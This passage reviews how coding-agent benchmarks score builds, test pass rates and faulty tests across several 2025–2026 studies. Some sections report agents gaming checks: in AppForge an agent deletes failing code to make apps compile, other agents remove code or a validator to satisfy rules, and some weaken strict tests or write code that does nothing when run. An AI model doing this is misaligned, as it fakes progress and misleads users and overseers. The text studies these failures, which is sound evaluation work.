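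ProgramBench partly protects against tests that require behavior the agent could not know about. The original program had to pass every test consistently, and since the agent can run that program, it can in principle discover any behavior the tests require. An audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an option missing from the documentation. The agent may still miss some behavior, because it has to find the right input to try among thousands. The 95% threshold for "almost resolved" allows for this, and on the median task a solution can fail 38 tests and still get the label. Those failures could be scattered oddities or every test of one feature, and the label doesn't distinguish between them.

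### SWE-Bench Mobile: when there is nothing to test

Agents sometimes deliver no code because they crash or run out of time. Leaving these tasks out of the average would inflate the score, as dropping failed builds would, and an agent could benefit by giving up on hard tasks. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang et al., 2026) prevents this by using fixed denominators of 50 tasks and 449 tests and counting a missing submission as failing all of its task's tests.

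The tasks are new features for the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Adding a feature to an existing app is a narrower job than writing a whole system. The agent gets a description of the feature, usually with a visual design, and a copy of the app's code, which has about 500,000 lines, and it submits a patch. For the same runs, the benchmark publishes a strict score, "task success", which requires every test of a task to pass, and a more lenient one, "test pass rate", which is the share of all 449 tests that pass, pooled across tasks (a micro average).

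In results from February 2026, the best of 22 combinations of scaffold and model reached 12% task success, and the highest test pass rate was 28.1%. The two scores often disagree:

| Scaffold and model | Task success | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 28.1% |
| Codex, GLM-4.6 | 12% | 19.6% |
| Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 28.1% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 27.4% |
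| OpenCode, GPT-5.1 | 6% | 7.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 | 0% | 7.1% |

The last two rows have the same test pass rate, which amounts to about 32 passed tests each. In OpenCode, GPT-5.1 completed three tasks, which would account for most of the 32 at about nine tests per task. In Codex, the same model completed no tasks, so all of its passed tests came from unfinished ones.

Partial credit can also show a difference that the strict score misses. Tian and colleagues tried 12 prompts with Claude Code and GLM-4.6. The plain prompt and one that told the agent to think about everything that could go wrong both led to 10% task success, but the test pass rate was 19.3% with the plain prompt and 26.7% with the other, a difference of about 33 tests. With only 50 tasks, each worth 2 percentage points, the strict score is too coarse to pick up modest improvements. It also varies by chance. Three identical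 runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6%, 8% and 6%.

Unlike all the tests discussed so far, these never run the software. They search the text of the patch for signs that the agent made the right kinds of changes, such as a new setting or an edit to the relevant file. Tian and colleagues chose this method because compiling the app takes a long time and tests on simulated phones give unstable results. They acknowledge that it cannot detect faults that appear only when the app runs, and they plan to add tests in a simulator. For now, a patch that doesn't compile could pass every test, so the test pass rate is not evidence that a patch works. The benchmark also has no build score that could identify patches that don't compile.

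### Why half the tests is not half the program

Whichever formula a benchmark uses, it starts by counting tests, so the result can differ from the share of the program that works. The two would match if every function had the same number of tests, each test failed only because of its own function, and all functions mattered equally, but none of these conditions holds in practice.

Li and colleagues give figures for both commands implemented and tests passed in agents' translations of taskwarrior, a to-do list manager. The original has more than 52 commands, and the agents typically implemented 10 to 12, or roughly a fifth. Their translations passed between 9.2% and 10.9% of the tests, about half the share of commands. Either the missing commands have more tests each than the implemented ones, or the implemented ones don't fully work, and the pass rate doesn't show which.

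The number of failed tests is a poor measure of how many faults a program has or how much work is left, because many tests run the same code before they reach the function they are meant to check. OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a version of tokei, a line counter, whose line counts were off by one. Nearly every test checks a line count, so this one mistake made 96% of the tests fail. A fault in a rarely used option would have failed only a few tests, even if it had taken longer to fix.

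The tests in SWE-Bench Mobile vary in importance. One task is to raise the number of custom emoji a user can save from 300 to 999. One of its five criteria is that the old limit is gone or has risen to at least 450, and another is that the patch contains "non-empty, meaningful code changes". Almost any honest attempt meets the second, yet it is listed alongside the change the user asked for. The most frequent failure, at 54%, was a missing feature flag, a switch that lets the company turn a new feature on for a few users at a time. An agent can write the feature correctly and still fail because it left out this switch. The omission may look minor, and a hobbyist wouldn't miss the switch, but a company that releases to 300 million people might refuse the patch without it.

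Tests that are too easy also give credit to programs that do nothing. Yang and colleagues measured this by running their tests on a dummy program that does no real work. When the test-writing agent had no quality checks, the dummy passed 18.5% of the tests on average, for example because a test checked only that the program exited normally. Automatic checks for weak tests reduced this to 3.7%, and the researchers then deleted every test that the dummy still passed. In a benchmark without this step, part of every pass rate may come from tests that an empty program would also pass. RepoMod-Bench checks that the original program passes every test, but this can't reveal tests that are too easy.

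Parts of the program may have no tests. In a sample of 100 projects, ProgramBench's suites execute 79.7% of the original source lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Coverage is much lower for some large programs, including FFmpeg (46.7%) and the documentation generator Doxygen (13.0%). An agent could pass every Doxygen test without reproducing most of what the code does. A test may also execute a line without checking its result.

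Writing a benchmark's tests from a list of requirements can bring the two shares closer together. Kong and colleagues did this for a second set of tasks, in which ARC and the other tools had to build working copies of six websites. The researchers split each site's requirements into a tree and wrote one test by hand for each item at the lowest level. A test passes only if every step in the browser succeeds. ARC's copy of the travel site Ctrip passed 75.4% of these tests, so about three quarters of the listed functions worked from start to finish. Using one test per item removes the problem of some features having more tests than others, but not the problem of shared code. On the railway booking site, users must log in before they can search for tickets and search before they can book, so a broken login page could make the tests for all three fail. The tests also carry equal weight, so in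 the online shop, a list of recently viewed products can count as much as a step in the payment process.

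## Software that builds but does not work

Many programs that build don't do what the user asked for. In 2025 and 2026 benchmarks of mobile apps and Java web applications, between two fifths and nearly all of the programs that built failed at least one required test.

### OpenHarmony Bench: eight models with nearly the same build rate

OpenHarmony is an open-source operating system for phones and other devices, closely related to Huawei's HarmonyOS. *OpenHarmony Bench* (August 2026) has 153 tasks, each a change to an existing app: 71 bug fixes, 32 short feature requests and 50 longer specifications that usually ask for several behaviors. One specification, for a chat app, asks for four behaviors: a plus button opens a tray of options, the text box grows with long messages, a Send button appears once the user types, and the Send button disappears when the user deletes the text.

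The harness builds the agent's version of the app. If the build fails, the agent gets up to five rounds of repair, in which it sees the build output but no test results. The harness then builds the app again, installs it on an emulated phone and operates the screen with a script. A task counts as complete only if the app builds and passes every check. Eight models each attempted every task three times in the same scaffold, Huawei's DevEco Code.

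| Model | First build | Final build | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 67.1% | 98.0% | 58.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 87.6% | 98.9% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 80.6% | 99.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 69.1% | 98.5% | 53.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.2% | 99.6% | 52.3% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 62.5% | 99.4% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 100.0% | 52.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 59.3% | 94.8% | 48.4% |

Even for GLM-5.2, which completed the most tasks, about 40% of the apps that built failed a check. For MiniMax-M3 it was 49%.

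The final build rate barely distinguishes most of the models because almost all of them score close to the maximum. Seven of the eight are within two percentage points of each other, or three tasks out of 153. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest final build rate, but it completed about ten fewer tasks per run than GLM-5.2, which has the second-lowest.

Across the eight models, the correlation between final build rate and full completion is 0.42, but it falls to −0.64 without MiniMax-M3, which is last on both. Eight models are too few for either figure to be reliable, but neither gives a reason to rank models by final build rate. The first-build rate spreads the models over 28 points and has a correlation of 0.67 with full completion, so most of the useful differences in build rate disappear during the repair rounds.

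Full completion separates the models better. GLM-5.2's worst run beat the best runs of five other models, but Kimi-K3's three runs ranged from 53.6% to 62.1%, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

The build rate is also high because every app already builds before the agent starts. An agent that returned all 153 projects unchanged should match DeepSeek-V4-Pro's perfect build rate but would complete no tasks, because the benchmark's developers kept only checks that fail on the unchanged app.

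The build rate doesn't fall on harder tasks either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final builds succeeded on all three kinds of task, but it completed 70.4% of the bug fixes, 55.2% of the short feature requests and only 24.0% of the specifications. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, since a specification has 2.8 checks on average and the other tasks have one. The specifications also take much more work, with reference solutions that change a median of 490 lines in 12 files, compared with 83 lines in two files for a bug fix.

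### The gap in late 2026

Newer models show the same pattern. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark in which agents take over projects partway through and make the next change the user wanted. It tested six combinations of scaffold and model. Two used Claude Code, with either Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5.5, and four used Codex CLI, with the Terra and Sol versions of GPT-5.6 or the Sol and Astra versions of GPT-6. Each combination attempted each of the 37 tasks, drawn from seven projects, once, with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

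Agents normally had to work out the current requirements from a long history of messages, and on average they fully delivered 5.0% of the tasks. When Wang and colleagues instead gave them the correct requirements, the projects passed the build check in 96.4% of cases and the check that earlier requirements still held in 91.0%, but they passed the tests for the requested change in only 9.0%. The researchers selected starting projects that pass the first two checks and fail the third, so an untouched project scores 100%, 100% and 0%, which is again a better build rate than the agents achieved.

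The 9% is surprisingly low for such strong models, and some of the tests may check for details that the written requirements leave out. Seven projects is also a small sample. But neither problem would make the build rate a better measure of whether the agents made the change.

Failed builds now account for a minority of failures in some benchmarks. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature in stages, recorded 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests for new behavior. In 236 of them (18.1%), the test suite didn't compile against the agent's code, often because a function had the wrong name or parameters. In the other 82%, the code compiled with the tests but behaved incorrectly.

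A build rate still reveals more about some models than others. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), also from October, attributes none of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's final failures mainly to a broken build. Those failures came from details such as time limits, output formats and older ways of calling a function that should have kept working. For Hy3 and Grok 4.6, build and runtime problems still made up a large share of failures, so a build score would reveal a weakness in those two models.

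### ScarfBench: compiling, starting and passing tests

When a mobile app already builds before the agent starts work, nearly all failed attempts still build at the end but fail the tests. ScarfBench (May 2026) has harder builds and also records whether the program starts, so it can show more precisely where attempts fail.

Its tasks are migrations between the Java frameworks Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus. A framework is ready-made code that directs web requests to the right function, connects to the database and creates the objects an application needs. Each framework does this differently, so a migration changes configuration and build files as well as code. Experts wrote 34 applications in all three frameworks. Each application can be migrated in six directions, which gives 204 tasks. Twenty-nine are "focused" applications, such as a file upload or a currency converter, that each exercise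 one application layer. The other five are whole applications, including a stock-trading site and a veterinary clinic's management system.

The harness has three gates. The application must compile, then start and signal that it is ready, before the tests run. An application that fails at one gate gets zero at all later ones. The "test success" that Pavuluri and colleagues report is therefore a gated pass rate, the share of tests passed with these zeros included.

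Each agent attempted the tasks with a single general prompt and again with "skills", which are packaged instructions for a specific pair of frameworks. They list the libraries, settings and code patterns of the old framework with their equivalents in the new one. These are the results for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6:

| Applications and instructions | Compiled | Started | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
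| Whole, general prompt | 57% | 30% | 5% |
| Whole, skills | 87% | 40% | 12% |
| Focused, general prompt | 47% | 24% | 12% |
| Focused, skills | 93% | 28% | 7% |

On focused applications, the skills nearly doubled the compile rate, but the share of tests passed fell from 12% to 7%. Measuring only compilation would have made the skills look like a great success.

The two compile rates with skills may be too high. Pavuluri and colleagues also publish results for each direction of migration, where the compile rates average only 63% for whole applications and 69% for focused ones. The start and test rates in those results agree with the table. Even if the 69% figure is correct, the compile rate on focused applications rose by about 22 points while the test result fell.

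Claude Code was the only one of the five agents whose test result on focused applications fell with skills. Each agent attempted each task once per condition, so the drop could be chance. The other four agents delivered more working functions with skills, though far fewer than their compile rates suggest. Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most. Its compile rate rose from 17% to 87%, its start rate from 7% to 61%, and its test result from 2% to 15%. Codex with GPT-5.4 went from 27% to 79% on compilation and from 3% to 14% on tests. Only one of the 204 tasks produced a migration that passed its whole test suite.

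An agent can have a higher compile rate in one migration direction than in another but a lower test pass rate. When Claude Code, with skills, migrated focused applications from Jakarta EE to Spring, 97% compiled, but the test pass rate was 2%. From Quarkus to Spring, only 52% compiled, but the test pass rate was 19%.

Experts defined 13 types of failure to find out why migrations failed. Two language models labeled each failed run, and the experts settled disagreements. The failure types show how much the three gates differ.

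Many of the compilation failures had little to do with the translated code. For Claude Code with focused applications, 52% of these failures were missing dependencies, such as a library version that had never been published. Another 23% involved Maven plugins, and only 17% were errors in the translated code.

Java frameworks connect an application's objects at startup. If one object needs another that nothing provides, the application can compile but fail to start. Such failures, together with database connection problems and missing classes, made up 38% of Claude Code's startup failures on whole applications. Another 28% were missing files, for example when the build produced one type of package and the launch command looked for another.

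On whole applications, 41% of Claude Code's test failures involved missing web addresses. In one migration, an agent converted the application's service interface but left out its web pages, so the order page returned "404 Not Found". Another 35% involved wrong content. On focused applications, about half the test failures were in a network category that includes programs listening on port 9080 while the tests contacted port 8080. Those programs may have the right functions and only one wrong setting, so the gap between compiling and passing tests is partly due to configuration.

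### AppForge: deleting the code that fails to compile

AppForge (October 2025) provides the clearest evidence that an agent can raise its build rate without producing more working software. Models wrote 101 Android apps from written descriptions, then received their compilation errors and tried again. The harness compiled each app, ran its tests on an emulated phone, and used a fuzzer, which feeds an app unexpected inputs, to look for crashes.

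GPT-4.1 compiled 6.9% of the apps on its first attempt and 74.3% after seeing the errors. Its average app also shrank from 367 lines of code to 58, and from eight files to fewer than three. The number of apps that passed every test was one both before and after the feedback. In a to-do list app, GPT-4.1 removed an error by deleting the body of the faulty function. Ran and colleagues call this "evading development" and found it in 91% of GPT-4.1's tasks and 65% of Kimi K2's.

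The table compares GPT-4.1 with three stronger models, before and after the feedback. The middle column shows the apps that compiled minus those that failed to start.

| Model | Compiled | Compiled and started | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7 → 75 | 5 → 9 | 1 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 → 69 | 40 → 48 | 8 → 14 |
| Claude-4-Opus | 81 → 91 | 72 → 80 | 12 → 15 |
| GPT-5-High | 46 → 83 | 41 → 58 | 15 → 19 |

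After the feedback, GPT-4.1 produced 68 more apps that compiled but only four more that started. Of its 75 compiled apps, 66 failed to start, up from two before. Launching each app once would have shown that almost all of the gain in compiled apps came from apps that did not start.

Most of the original errors were small. About 73 of GPT-4.1's 94 build failures occurred because the app's configuration file lacked `android:exported`, an attribute Android has required since version 12. Adding it takes a few words and doesn't change the program's code.

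Part of the shrinkage could be only apparent. The task prompt asks for the "files to be revised", so a model might have answered an error message by returning only the corrected file, which would make its app look smaller even if it had deleted no code. That can't explain the emptied function in the to-do list app.

Compiler feedback did help the other three models. GPT-5-High fully completed four more apps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro six more. When Ran and colleagues let two models continue for more rounds, Qwen3-Coder's compile rate rose from 33.7% to 98% and DeepSeek-V3's from 7.9% to 63.4%. But their functional test scores stopped improving after two or three rounds, at about 23% and 14%.

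Even among apps that passed every test, more than half crashed at least once under the fuzzer. The tests followed the normal path through each function, such as tapping a named button and checking that the right element appeared, while the fuzzer tried actions outside that path. Many crashes happened when apps called outside libraries or the operating system with values those couldn't handle. The samples are small, since no model had more than 19 apps that passed every test.

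### DepWareTrans: when feedback includes the tests

The AppForge models received only compiler errors as feedback. In one industrial project, giving the agent failed tests as well was not enough to solve the problem.

In *DepWareTrans*, published in August 2026, Chand, Pretschner and colleagues used GPT-5.3 Codex to translate a company's time-tracking application from Java to Kotlin. The application has 51,000 lines of code in 1,470 files and about 400 daily users. Java and Kotlin code can run together in one program, so the researchers could translate one file at a time, rebuild the whole application and run its tests. With feedback, the model saw compiler errors and test failures and had up to ten attempts per file. The rates below are shares of files, and the last column counts a file only if the application compiled and passed all its tests with the translated file in place.

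| Module | Files | Compiled, without → with feedback | Compiled and passed tests, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly working hours | 128 | 25.0% → 96.9% | 11.7% → 16.4% |
| Time recording | 68 | 17.7% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Orders | 180 | 20.0% → 54.4% | 1.1% → 1.1% |
| Whole application | 1,470 | 22.1% → 38.2% | 8.5% → 9.4% |

In the time-recording module, feedback enabled GPT-5.3 Codex to get every file to compile, but none of them passed the tests. The model had been told about the test failures, since the feedback included them.

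Chand and colleagues blame translating connected files separately. A file may depend on names and types in a dozen others, and repairing one file can't make them all consistent again. When the researchers had the model translate connected files together, in batches of up to 25, every batch eventually compiled and passed the tests.

The batches had no limit on the number of attempts, and at least one needed more than eight rounds of feedback. The same tests guided the repairs and scored the result, so the 100% is weaker evidence than a pass on hidden tests. Even so, the gap between the two rates disappeared when the model could see the tests and change all the code they depended on.

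### Why a build is easy to satisfy

A compiler checks whether code is consistent with itself and with the libraries it uses, but not whether it does what the user asked. An agent can therefore remove an error by either correcting the faulty code or deleting it, and the build result is the same. In Java, for example, a function that returns nothing will compile with an empty body, and a function that must return a list will compile if it returns an empty one.

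When an agent sees only build errors, each round of repair brings the software closer to compiling, but improves the software's behavior only where a compile error kept a working function from running. GPT-5-High probably completed its extra apps this way.

Deletion is only one explanation for the gap, and perhaps not the main one. AppForge documents it directly, but the failures in ScarfBench look mostly like incomplete or misconfigured work, and the build and completion rates in *OpenHarmony Bench* can't distinguish a deleted feature from one the agent tried and failed to implement. An agent may also stop before it has written everything. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (Le-Anh, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on eight C projects of 11,000 to 84,000 lines. All eight translations compiled, but they kept only about half of the features in the originals'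 documentation, according to an AI judge. The paper's own tool, RustPrint, had the same 100% compile rate but kept 93% to 98% of the features, depending on the model. RustPrint guides its repairs with a documentation comparison similar to the judge's, which gives it an advantage on this measure.

Agents often make the same mistake with checks they design themselves. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a helper function or stand-in instead. For example, a new routine for merging data can pass the agent's own test while the live service still calls the old one. *AgentSWE* (October 2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, describes "hollow runtimes", code that reads as complete but does no work when it runs. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026),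 DeepSeek-based agents that wrote tests often removed runtime failures by weakening or dropping strict checks.

A harness can check for deletions, but the check can miss some of them, and the code that is kept may not compile. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a November study, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable repaired code that violated automated rules, and some repairs satisfied a rule by removing the code that broke it. Adding a check for removed or emptied files significantly increased the share of genuine repairs, meaning those that compiled and kept the feature, for Haiku and Sonnet. Fable's share rose by 8 points, which could be chance. The check led Fable to keep files that it would otherwise have deleted, but nine of its rewrites in one project then failed to compile. In another case, an agent satisfied a rule about the code's structure by deleting a validator, and the check missed the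 deletion because it looked only for missing or empty files.

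## Working code that scores as a failure

Scores can also be too low, even zero, for code that works or would work after one small repair. This happens when the program fails to start and its correct code goes untested, when a single defect makes almost every test fail, or when the benchmark's own tests or environment are faulty.

### Services that never started

*ABC-Bench*, the benchmark of web back ends from January 2026, measures separately whether a service starts and whether it passes its tests, so it gives an idea of how much a gate can hide. Its 224 tasks come from open-source projects in eight programming languages. An agent running GPT-5 created each task by removing from a working project the code that handles one group of web requests, such as those that post, list and delete comments. The model under test has to write that code again. It gets a working environment for 132 tasks,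 and for the other 92 it also has to write a Dockerfile that installs everything the service needs. The harness builds a container image from the submission, starts the service and sends it requests, and a service that doesn't start gets no credit.

On the 92 tasks, about 78% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's services started, and about 80% of those passed every test. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, fewer than half of each model's services started, but more than 80% of those passed every test. The paper's main text calls the second percentage for each model a pass rate of functional tests, but the formula in its appendix counts whole tasks rather than individual tests.

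Multiplying the two rates gives the share of the 92 tasks that a model completed. This is about 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 40% for GPT-5, if GPT-5's rates are close to 50% and 80%. Most of GPT-5's failures were services that never ran, so its lower total doesn't necessarily mean that it is much worse at writing back-end code.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5 appears smaller on tasks with a ready-made environment. Over all 224 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 63.2% and GPT-5 49.4%. Subtracting the estimated results on the 92 tasks where the model has to set up the environment leaves about 64% and 56% on the other 132. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then lead by about 8 points on the 132 tasks and about 22 points on the 92. These estimates are rough because the paper's text gives only limits for GPT-5's two rates.

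Some errors that stop a service from starting are small. A Dockerfile instruction that copies a file from the wrong directory, for example, can take one line to correct, but the harness gives the service a zero, the same score as an empty directory. Across the benchmark, GPT-5 made 19 errors of this type, labeled "path missing", and 30 logic errors, in which the service ran but behaved incorrectly.

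### How good was the hidden code?

GPT-5 would probably have completed less than 80% of the tasks if all its services had started. Its 80% covers only the services it got running, and the projects that are easiest to start are probably easier in other ways too. They may be smaller, need no database or use a language the model knows well. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, completed 64.4% of the Go tasks in the whole benchmark and none of the Rust tasks. Any Rust service that failed to start would lower the model's start rate without affecting its conditional rate.

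This selection effect also makes the models' conditional rates hard to compare, because each rate covers a different set of tasks. Suppose GPT-5 started 45 of the 92 services and 37 of those passed every test (82%). The tests never reached the code in the other 47, so GPT-5 could have written correct code for anywhere from 40% of the tasks, if none of that code was correct, to 91%, if all of it was. The same range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about 62% to 84%. Because the ranges overlap, we cannot tell from the published rates which model wrote correct code more often. A fair comparison would use only the tasks both models started, or give both models the same working environment.

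There is some evidence that code left untested because of a failed build is worse than code that builds. In AppForge, the apps that GPT-5-High compiled only after seeing its errors appear to have passed a much smaller share of their tests than those it compiled on its first attempt. The *ABC-Bench* figures fit this pattern, since both models completed about 80% or more of the services they started, but only an estimated 56% to 64% of the tasks that came with an environment. However, the same difference would appear if the 92 tasks without a supplied environment simply involved easier code, which they may.

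GPT-5 could probably have started more of the services with more attempts. The GPT-5 agent that created the benchmark had already got all 92 running at least once, by writing container files and building an image for each project. The researchers then removed these files from the tasks. The agent had an advantage, because the code it launched was complete and the pipeline discarded any project it couldn't get to work. Even so, a start rate below 50% seems to reflect what GPT-5 delivered in a single run more than what it could do.

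### One mistake that fails nearly every test

A program can build and start but still score close to zero because of one defect. This happened in RepoMod-Bench when OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.5 translated tokei into 3,241 lines of Go. Li and colleagues describe the translation as otherwise competent, but an off-by-one error reduced its score to 3.6%. The other three agents' versions passed between 87.2% and 100% of the tests.

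The same agent's version of taskwarrior scored 10.9%, three times as high, although agents typically left out most of that program's commands. Li and colleagues conclude that pass rate alone "can understate agent capability", because a nearly complete translation with one serious defect can score below a shallow one.

The most direct way to confirm this would be to correct the line count and run the tests again. Li and colleagues don't report doing this, but an earlier experiment of theirs comes close. They ran Claude Code five times in a row on each of ten projects. Each session had no memory of the previous one but started with the files that session had left. The harness ran the hidden tests after every session.

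| Project | After one session | After five sessions |
|---|---|---|
| tokei | 7.6% | 96.4% |
| httpie-xh (web client) | 86.1% | 96.0% |
| jq | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| taskwarrior | 19.9% | 21.1% |
| Average of all ten projects | 66.6% | 77.6% |

After one session, taskwarrior had the higher pass rate, but tokei was much closer to being finished. Tokei's translation had one critical bug, which a later session fixed. Taskwarrior was missing dozens of commands, and four more sessions raised its pass rate by only about one percentage point. The average across all ten projects rose by 11 points, but tokei alone contributed almost 9 of them. The other nine projects gained 2.4 points on average, so repeated sessions helped little unless a single defect was keeping the score low.

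The experiment used an early version of the benchmark with a different configuration, and each project went through the five sessions only once. Li and colleagues publish only the first and last scores, so tokei may have needed anywhere from one to four extra sessions. The agent doesn't always find the problem in a fresh session. The Git tool charcoal-cli scored 2.6% after the first session and 1.5% after the last.

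A low score with a single cause can still take a lot of work to fix. In the main experiment, the two agents running GPT-5.2 passed only 2.9% and 5.7% of the tests for the secret scanner gitleaks, while the two running Claude Opus 4.5 passed more than 90%. Gitleaks finds passwords and keys by matching text patterns, and Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to differences between the pattern-matching libraries of Go and Rust. Some patterns that work in Go fail silently in Rust or match the wrong text. Fixing this could require checking and rewriting many patterns.

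### Does software that doesn't start deserve any credit?

These scores are right as a measure of what the agent delivered, because a user gains nothing from a service that doesn't start or a line counter that gives wrong counts. In *ABC-Bench*, the Dockerfile was part of the job, and dropping the gate would reward agents for skipping the setup.

The reply is weaker if the user can repair the software or ask the agent to. A developer who sees that a Dockerfile copies the wrong directory can correct the line or paste the error message back to the agent. For that developer, a service with one wrong path is worth much more than an empty directory, but the build gate scores both as zero. A test pass rate doesn't measure this value either, as tokei and taskwarrior show.

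Measuring what an agent could deliver after one repair requires letting it make the repair and running the tests again. AppForge did roughly this. With compiler feedback, GPT-5-High compiled 37 more apps, but only four more passed every test. For this model, a few of the apps that had failed to compile were nearly finished, but many more weren't. A repair can therefore help much less than the conditional pass rate suggests.

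Some scores of zero are questionable even as a measure of delivery. In ScarfBench, some migrated applications failed because they listened on a different port from the one the tests contacted, which a user could have worked around by typing a different address. A zero doesn't measure delivery at all when the software does what the user asked and a faulty test rejects it.

### Tests that require unstated details

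Most of the evidence on faulty tests comes from benchmarks in which agents change existing software. These benchmarks use tests from the original developers' changes. The developers wrote those tests to check one particular solution, so a different solution can meet the request and still fail.

SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude such tasks. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), from February, describes a second look at 138 of the 500. These were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to have serious faults:

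- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required one specific implementation. In a task for the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions this name. Any solution that names the function differently fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functionality that the description didn't request. In a task for the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three problems, but the description covers only one of them.
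- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which it chose because o3 often failed them. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't examine may include more. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which means about 95 failed tasks.

Models sometimes pass faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. Faulty tests can therefore fail a model that solves the problem on its own and pass one that has seen the original solution.

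OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the code and the ability to run the tests investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks classed as broken (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates overall that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specified one space and the hidden test required two.

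Some of these faults can raise scores, because tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Without those tasks, the two reviews nearly agree on the share of tasks where correct work could be rejected, at about 23% for the agents and 25% for the engineers. Both figures could be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

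The best models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, even with a quarter of its tasks at risk, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks by choosing the expected details, remembering the original solution or copying it. We therefore can't assume that a perfect agent would score 75%.

### What happened after repairs

In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published a revised version of the benchmark. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Of these 480 tasks, 403 had faults of a kind that can make correct solutions fail:

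| Main fault | Tasks repaired or discarded |
|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or environment | 247 |
| Test requirement missing from the description | 141 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 15 |

Faulty grading lowered scores on only some of the 403 tasks. Many of the grading repairs only make the harness run the relevant tests instead of every test in the project, and these probably changed few scores. Other repairs clearly mattered. In some tasks, a correct solution had to update an example configuration file that the hidden tests also change. The old harness could not add its tests when the agent had edited that file, and 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed for this reason.

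Missing requirements had a large effect in the tasks that Dan and colleagues examined. Of 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, 18 had gone unsolved by every agent they tried on the old version. After the repairs, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18. One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents reported the folder name `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`. Once the description said to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems solved the task.

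On the revised benchmark, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code completed all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%). The rise from 80.3% in July does not show how many correct solutions the old tests had rejected, because the models are newer, the revision dropped 89 tasks, and clearer descriptions make tasks easier. Repairing a description changes the code an agent writes, unlike repairing the grading program, which changes only how the same code is scored.

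### How many failures were really correct code?

An audit can show that a test might reject correct code, but not how often it did. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure this by regrading old submissions with less strict tests (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026).

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol first read each task's description and tests. They flagged a task if both thought that a reasonable correct solution could fail. On tasks with known answers, they flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. In one flagged task, a date widget in the web framework Django should stop crashing when it receives a very large year. The test requires the widget to return the text "0-0-0", which is not in the description.

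Aggarwal and Hu then collected 2,186 failed patches for flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks from the top 30 leaderboard submissions. All of them preserved existing behavior and failed only the tests for the fix itself. After Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the test requirements that the task descriptions didn't specify, 61% of the patches passed.

Looser tests let more code pass even if the original tests were fair. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected missed a case that a good fix should handle. Some of the 61% are probably also wrong, so Aggarwal and Hu treat that figure as an upper limit. The 30 submissions had about 3,800 failures on the 500 tasks, so overly strict tests explain at most about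 a third of them.

*SWE-Duel* (2026) found a much lower rate in October. In this benchmark, one agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent has to repair the code. Two of the researchers examined 50 repairs that had passed all the other tests but failed the one for the bug. The bug was still there in 45 of them, two were unclear, and three were correct, so 6% had been wrongly rejected (95% confidence interval 2% to 16%). A test written to expose one planted bug may depend less on incidental details than a test from a real project's history.

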